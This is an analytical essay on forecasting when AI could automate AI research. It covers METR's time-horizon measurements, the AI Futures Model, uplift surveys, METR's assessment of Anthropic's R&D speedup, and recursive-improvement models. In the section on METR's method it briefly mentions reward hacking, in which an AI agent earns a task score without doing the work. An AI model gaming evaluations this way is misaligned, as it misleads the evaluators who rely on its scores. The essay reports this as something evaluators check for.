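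Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was better read as a loose upper limit. If training a giant network would work by 2050 and someone finds a more efficient method first, AI arrives sooner. Cotra had made the same point, but treated her result as a central estimate because delays she hadn't modelled might offset the effect of better methods. This answers the charge that she ignored new ideas, but it also makes 2050 less convincing as a median, since the date is right only if two errors of unknown size cancel out.

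Yudkowsky also cited "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's estimate of 2052 was 32 years away when it was made. Matthew Barnett checked the rule against a collection of past predictions and found that, excluding dates beyond 2100, the median prediction was 25 years away. The closeness of Cotra's estimate to Platt's law is a fair reason to suspect it, but can't show which of Cotra's inputs was wrong.

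### Which inputs have held up

According to Alexander in 2026, Cotra and Davidson were close on the growth of spending and the price of computation, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They made a small error by not accounting for companies now training their largest models for longer. The large error was in algorithms, which Cotra expected to become about 30% more efficient each year but which have improved by about 200% a year. Over six years, algorithms become about 5 times as efficient at the rate Cotra expected and 729 times as efficient at the actual rate.

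Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a single study of image recognition. In it, Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't aim directly at a system nobody has built, as they can at a well-defined test. Later research found that the measured rate varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, which leave more room for improvement. Cotra said she had spent less time on this input than on the others. In 2022, a reader of her update asked about newer data in which efficiency doubled every year.

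A good sensitivity test might have exposed the problem. In 2022 Alexander changed several inputs at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He had assumed faster progress in algorithms, but also slower progress in hardware and a spending limit one-tenth as high, so the changes partly cancelled. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, pointed out that Cotra had used fixed values for the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms. If she had used probability distributions for these too, her model would have given early dates more probability than the 8% it gave for 2030 or sooner.

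Yudkowsky was right that the 2050 date was probably too late, but so far he has not been right about the reason. Researchers have made faster progress with neural networks than Cotra expected, without replacing them. The technique of letting a model reason for longer before it answers took off in 2024. Alexander considers it important, but not the kind of break that Yudkowsky predicted.

The training requirement is harder to judge, because nobody can measure it until transformative AI exists. The low end of Cotra's estimates already looks wrong. If the largest run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and algorithms are 729 times as efficient as in 2020, developers have passed the equivalent of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in Cotra's units. That is more than 30 times her median for the lifetime anchor, and AI has not yet changed the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Alexander also rules out the shortest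 horizons, arguing that AI can now do tasks that take people hours and still falls short of AGI. That inference is less secure, because Cotra's horizon describes how long a system must act during training before it gets useful feedback, and a system trained on short exercises may still learn to carry out long tasks.

Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of compute models now fall in the 2030s, and call for independent researchers to test the models as rigorously as climate models are tested. Researchers can't use the models to check one another, because Davidson took his training requirement from Cotra, and Crox took most of his model from Davidson. The match between the corrected date of 2030 and current opinion, which Alexander notes with approval, isn't a test either, because many of the people who hold that opinion have been reading these models for years. The AI Futures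 Model relies less on comparisons with the brain and more on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which researchers can measure now.

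## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do

METR defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 the horizon was doubling in under four months, and the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, based its timelines largely on this trend.

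### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each one is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses estimates instead.

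An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR's staff check suspicious runs for "reward hacking", in which the agent earns the score without doing the work. They then fit a logistic curve that predicts success from task length. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the left side to 80% gives t = h / 4^(1/b), which is the 80% horizon.

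In March 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, b would be about 0.85, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at roughly four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate. But a company that wants to leave AI unsupervised may care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

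A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, though agents usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chances vary from task to task. In METR's original measurements, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers, and someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

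### How fast horizons are doubling

In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times under the two versions.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
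| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly tests the new tasks, because METR didn't rerun the models from before 2023 and kept their old scores.

Part of the acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the measured growth between them is faster. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

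Some doublings may also have been easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so a trend that includes those years may exaggerate how fast AI was improving.

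But the fast pace continued. On METR's version 1.1 tasks, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months.

The post *METR Time Horizons* put the new growth rate at about tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold, and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of total computing power, the amount it uses can't keep growing faster than the total.

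The slowdown hadn't appeared by the time METR released a new plot with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about one working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, which is almost exactly tenfold a year. However, a trend fitted over a long period would be slow to show a change in the last few months.

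### From three hours to a work-year

If every doubling takes D months, the wait for a horizon to grow from H₀ to H is

wait = D × log₂(H / H₀)

A work-year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 3.1 hours to 2,000 takes 9.3 doublings, or 37 months if each doubling takes four months. Starting in March 2026, that growth would let AI succeed at year-long tasks 80% of the time by April 2029. The table shows other cases.

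| 80% horizon required | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | August 2027 | February 2028 | July 2029 |
| One work-year | July 2028 | April 2029 | August 2031 |
| Three work-years | December 2028 | November 2029 | July 2032 |
| 100 work-years | March 2030 | July 2031 | July 2035 |

If the length of tasks AI can do keeps doubling every four months, requiring three work-years instead of one adds only about six months. A return to the old doubling time of seven months would delay the one-work-year milestone by 28 months. Starting from 16-hour tasks at a 50% success rate, AI would reach work-year tasks at that success rate in July 2028, nine months before it reached them at 80%.

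The starting point is much less certain than these dates suggest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, advises against taking the figure literally. The task suite contains few very long tasks, the best models already succeed at most of them, and the human times are often guesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. METR (2026) also described a statistical mistake, and correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

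These errors have a limited effect on the date because the horizon grows so quickly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. If those times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, horizons would be 2.3 times too long or too short. With the horizon doubling every four months, that would shift the date by five months. Even the whole interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to only about 15 months.

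The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR may have biased the results by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have been growing faster than the trend shows.

### The AI Futures Model

A straight extrapolation leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project tried to include this in the model it released in December 2025, which projects progress as AI automates coding and then the rest of AI research.

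The model begins with coding. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model converts this into an amount of effective compute. AI does a growing share of the programming before it reaches that level, so researchers get their experiments running sooner.

Once AI can do all the coding, progress depends more on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Taste matters because experiments use scarce computing power. More programmers would not remove that limit, but a company whose AI picked better experiments would learn more from each one. This second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher.

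As in Davidson's model, both kinds of automation speed up the growth of effective compute. But improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger.

### Whether each doubling is easier than the last

The model has 33 parameters, and changing one of them can move its predicted date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Thomas Kwa. That parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before.

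Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes g times as long as the last. Then n doublings take

T × (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

months. With T at four months and a start at 3.1 hours, small changes in g have large effects.

| Each doubling takes | Wait for one work-year | Wait for three work-years | Wait for 100 work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 25 months | 27 months | 33 months |
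| The same time | 37 months | 44 months | 64 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 57 months | 73 months | 143 months |

The exact requirement matters a great deal in the bottom row but hardly at all in the top row, where the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The AI Futures Model widens the range further because it measures doublings against effective compute and assumes that growth in computing power slows after about 2030. Any doublings that remain by then take more years as well as more computation.

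There is a reasonable argument that doublings should get easier as tasks get longer. Someone who can manage a two-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a four-year one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require learning to plan. If people can work on a problem for as long as it takes, an AI that matched them in every way would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling can never reach. But long tasks also give developers fewer training examples and slower feedback, which could make doublings harder. METR found that a steady exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. That is evidence against strong acceleration in those years, but it can't rule out a change at horizons that no AI had yet reached.

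The forecast published alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025 already allowed for faster doublings. One of its two methods extended METR's trend and gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the last. The other estimated when AI would master a set of research engineering tasks, then added time for AI to learn the skills those tasks don't cover.

Uncertainty about the doublings helps explain how 2027 could be the most likely year for the scenario in *AI 2027* when its authors' medians were later. A hypothetical forecaster requires one work-year and starts from 3.1 hours in March 2026. She gives a 40% chance to the top row of the table and 30% to each of the middle and bottom rows, which put the milestone in April 2028, April 2029 and December 2030 respectively. Her most likely year is 2028, but her median falls in 2029. If she writes a scenario set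 in 2028 and a journalist takes that year as her median, her actual median will look like a one-year delay when she publishes it. Newspapers made this mistake with *AI 2027*.

### The April 2026 update

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four main reasons for the change:

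- They switched to version 1.1 of METR's measurements.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The first three reasons overlap heavily, because the new measurements and the new models persuaded them that horizons were doubling faster. Some of the update therefore depends on METR's choice of tasks. Assuming a constant doubling time from a 3.1-hour horizon gives a rough estimate of how much the last two reasons contribute. AI would reach three work-years in 60 months if horizons doubled every 5.5 months, and in 44 months if they doubled every four. Lowering the requirement to one work-year saves only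 another six months. Lifland's median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's even though Lifland did not lower the requirement, which also suggests that the faster doubling mattered most.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also considered evidence other than the benchmark, including the annualised revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had reached more than $2.5 billion nine months after release. They also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the figure to 75%. The comparison pointed to an Automated Coder in 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected full automation sooner, but noted that many other researchers disagreed.

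### A model with eight parameters

Kwa objected that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle whether doublings get easier, so his model leaves them out. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, and its main output is f, the fraction of AI research and development that AI can automate. If AI does its share almost instantly, people can focus on the rest and finish 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles their speed, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

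The fraction rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve:

f / (1 − f) = (C × S / E)^v

Here C is computing power, S is the efficiency of algorithms, E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v sets how quickly better AI turns into more automation. A second equation describes how efficiency improves:

rate of improvement in S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

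L is the number of human researchers, and α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help. A higher β makes each further percentage gain in efficiency harder to find.

A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumed that AI could automate between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. If the share was 37.5%, the midpoint, then f / (1 − f) was 0.6 and must rise 165-fold, to 99, for AI to automate 99% of the tasks. With v in the middle of Kwa's range, that takes about two million times as much effective compute. Computing power was growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, the increase would take about five and a half years, until the second half of 2031. The fast and slow ends of the range for v give early 2029 and mid-2034.

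The median of the full simulations is 2032. Kwa made three assumptions that he considered conservative: AI never automates 100% of the work, people can't make up for a hard task by doing more of the easy ones, and the underlying improvement in AI doesn't speed up by itself. He argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In his simulations, the date fell after 2036 only when automation was slow and returns diminished steeply.

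Kwa's model is useful because it still gives a date in the early 2030s without using time horizons or research taste. But Kwa based it on the AI Futures Model, so the two agree partly because they share assumptions. Kwa also chose the inputs by educated guesswork in about 15 hours of work, and doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI automated so little AI research before 2025. Automating 99% of AI research is also a different milestone from AGI, which would have to do all other cognitive work too.

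### Clean tasks and messy work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work, and argues that the tasks behind it are unrealistic. METR agrees with part of this. Real jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that no program can score. In its own studies, METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

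The bias may grow because developers train models on the same kind of task. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, which also makes a task suitable for METR's suite. METR therefore added work that needs judgement in the November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers found none of the AI evaluations designed by the models useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented these results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as evidence about AI's ability to speed up AI research. The results bear directly on whether AI could take over the parts of research that follow coding.

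*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the objection with figures from inside the companies. Naam estimates that extrapolating METR's trend gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times what OpenAI's data on real research tasks showed and 177 times what Google's showed, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

Naam took the 26.7 hours from a conversion of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, not from a METR measurement. Doubling 3.1 hours every four months from March would have given only about 9 hours by September. When he compares the same models, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times. Naam also answers critics who say some of the tasks may be impossible. If a fifth of the jobs that staff hand over can't be done as described, no AI will reach 80% at any length.

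The usual reply is that a shorter horizon on real work only delays the date. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though from very different starting points. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months. This assumes that horizons on real work grow as fast as METR's, but Naam finds that OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October. Four months of data from one company can't establish a long-term rate. If the difference in growth persists, though, the delay will be much longer than 20 months.

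### Where the finishing line is

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that their method had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagreed strongly about whether doublings of the time horizon would get easier.

The first weakness is tolerable if steady doubling continues and some finite horizon is enough. If one forecaster requires a horizon of one work-month and another requires 100 work-years, their thresholds differ by a factor of 1,200, but with a doubling every four months their dates are only about three and a half years apart. The weakness is more serious if an Automated Coder needs abilities that longer tasks of the same kind don't test, such as noticing that a project is no longer worth finishing, because AI could then pass any horizon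 threshold while companies still needed their engineers.

The disagreement about doublings is harder to resolve, because the forecasts differ most at horizons that METR has barely begun to measure. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers' work, and by November they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

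## Forecasting from how much AI speeds up AI research

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. It matters more than the length of task an AI can finish when an AI company decides whether it still needs its programmers. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues began using programmers' uplift and AI companies' revenue, as well as time horizons, to forecast the Automated Coder. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI.

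### Extrapolating the gain from AI

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is uplift minus 1. The August method assumes that this gain doubles at regular intervals. If each doubling takes D months, the wait for uplift to grow from U₀ to U is

wait = D × log₂((U − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain (uplift minus 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The full AI Futures Model uses an uplift of 32 instead of 20, but this adds only three and a half months.

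The present uplift and the doubling time matter more. The table keeps the requirement at 20 and starts in mid-August 2026.

| Present uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | July 2028 | May 2029 | June 2030 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |

Kokotajlo had evidence for every row. A METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for all AI research work, not just coding. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey.

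In the staff surveys, reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The gain above 1 had therefore grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Part of that growth came from one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and correcting for it gave a doubling time of about three and a half months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

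Revenue is easier to measure than uplift. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But revenue also depends on prices and on customers who have nothing to do with AI research. Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, but this is weak confirmation because the same people chose the inputs for all three.

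Each of them weighted the methods and published a forecast that assumes AI development goes as fast as technically possible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

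Their 10% dates are five months apart, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. They agreed that it could happen very soon but disagreed about how long it might take if it didn't.

### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

In early 2025 METR ran a controlled trial in which experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why a second trial, begun that August, gave unreliable results. More and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any work without AI, and those who refused were probably the ones it helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't accurately time people who ran several AI agents at once.

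Forecasters therefore rely on what people report. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People who can write code faster will write some that wasn't worth writing before, so value rises less than speed. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. The gain in value thus rose from 30% to 100% in a year, doubling about every seven months, and respondents expected that growth to slow.

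Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but says this almost certainly overstates the increase in productivity. Redwood Research argues in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold uplift should mean Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its staff could instead fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. In April, Redwood thought an uplift that large was very unlikely. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

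Constant exaggeration does limited harm to a forecast. If staff report a gain of 3 when the real gain is 1, the forecast is too early by 1.6 doublings, or eight months at Kokotajlo's rate. Exaggeration that grows each year does much more harm because it also makes the doubling time wrong.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment avoids part of this problem by measuring how quickly Anthropic's models improve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models for free.

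The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

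METR then guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The pace had risen by 0.9 times the old one, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times the old one. The same calculation with the figure for all developers gives only 1.3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, but thought that something other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

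Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also has some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, since it depends on companies for access. One member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it.

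Still, METR's conclusion went further than Anthropic's public position. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR doesn't appear to have simply repeated Anthropic's preferred message, though its estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's data.

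### Was AI the cause?

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that continued after METR's report. Perhaps Anthropic's ECI scores began rising faster in late 2025 because the company got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had gotten a year earlier. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that learn to reason through this kind of training. Nobody credited AI programmers with that acceleration, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor, and each company may have sped up only once.

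This fits METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025, but not its view that AI explains most of the acceleration now, though the evidence for the second view is in the part Anthropic removed.

The shape of the trend is also uncertain. The data from public models alone could show a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models in METR's chart rule this out. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the data also fit a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, which would be a smaller but still real acceleration. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes also mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest cause.

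OpenAI's data provide another check. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's researchers had greatly increased their use of AI since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should presumably see a similar speedup. However, the number of experiments depends on available computing power, and AI could still speed up research by helping people choose better experiments, which a count wouldn't show.

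### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic's researchers must be working roughly ten times faster. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

She starts from the fact that better algorithms are only one of two sources of progress, the other being larger training runs. Let c be the yearly growth of training computation and s the yearly improvement in algorithms, both measured in logarithms so that they add. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, algorithms must improve m times as fast, where

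c + m·s = 2(c + s), so m = 2 + c/s

m is 3 if the two sources used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but widens it to between 2 and 3 because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model:

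speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, labour must increase by a factor of m², which is between 4 and 9.

Finally, Cotra assumes, as the AI Futures Model does, that new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic used to offset this by hiring more people and buying more computing power, which kept progress steady. At twice the pace, researchers use up easy ideas faster, but hiring hasn't sped up to match, so uplift must keep growing to maintain the new pace. She guesses that after several months uplift must be about 10. Every researcher would then get ten days of work done each day, which is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams waste time coordinating.

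Each assumption can change the answer considerably:

- With m at 2.5, the second step gives an uplift of 6.3. If labour had 60% of the weight instead of half, it would give 4.6, and with 40% it would give 9.9.
- In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that computing power for experiments probably contributed to the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth only in *training* computation. If Anthropic now has twice as much computing power for experiments as the old trend predicts, the required uplift falls from 6.3 to 3.1.
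- METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, would give an uplift of between 2.2 and 2.7 at this step.

Cotra notes that her figure is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report. This gives her figure some support, but people have overestimated their own uplift before, and she considers the figure very uncertain.

If the uplift is 10, the August forecast was much too late. About one more doubling of the gain would bring the uplift to Kokotajlo's threshold of 20, and at five months per doubling, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2027. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

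### The November forecasts

On 10 November Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts, citing METR's report as their biggest reason. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance that an SAR would arrive before 2029.

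They used several simple methods and a filtered version of their full model.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in how much uplift each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
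| Davidson's toy model | 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The later date for research taste allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The ECI method gives December if staff report their uplift accurately, and July if AI contributed almost nothing a year ago. Most of the simple methods leave out further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, so their dates could easily be too late. But nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate or on reports from Anthropic and its staff, and if those figures are too high, most of the dates are too early.

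Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, and an SAR before that, provided that AI can keep speeding up its own improvement without more computing power. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain when this could happen. Let r be the number of times software doubles in quality when total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research and better software means proportionally more research, each doubling of software quality takes

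2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. With r at 1 the pace is constant. With r at 2 each doubling takes 71% as long, so if the first takes four months, even an unlimited number would take less than 14 months in total. With r at one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress slows down. A forecast of superintelligence within a year therefore needs r to stay well above 1 while computing power hardly grows.

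The February 2027 date comes from the full model, which Lifland and colleagues ran with many combinations of inputs. They kept only the runs in which AI had sped progress up to 1.7 times its old pace by November 2026. In Kokotajlo's August version, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speed-up that large was less than 4%. The remaining runs are therefore unusual, and in them AI tends to be good at research already and progress continues very quickly.

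This is a valid way to update if the model is right and the inputs were wrong. But a result this unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt the model. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. They also looked for errors in the model but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published data that seemed to show an even larger acceleration. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. For N tokens, which are words or parts of words,

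loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

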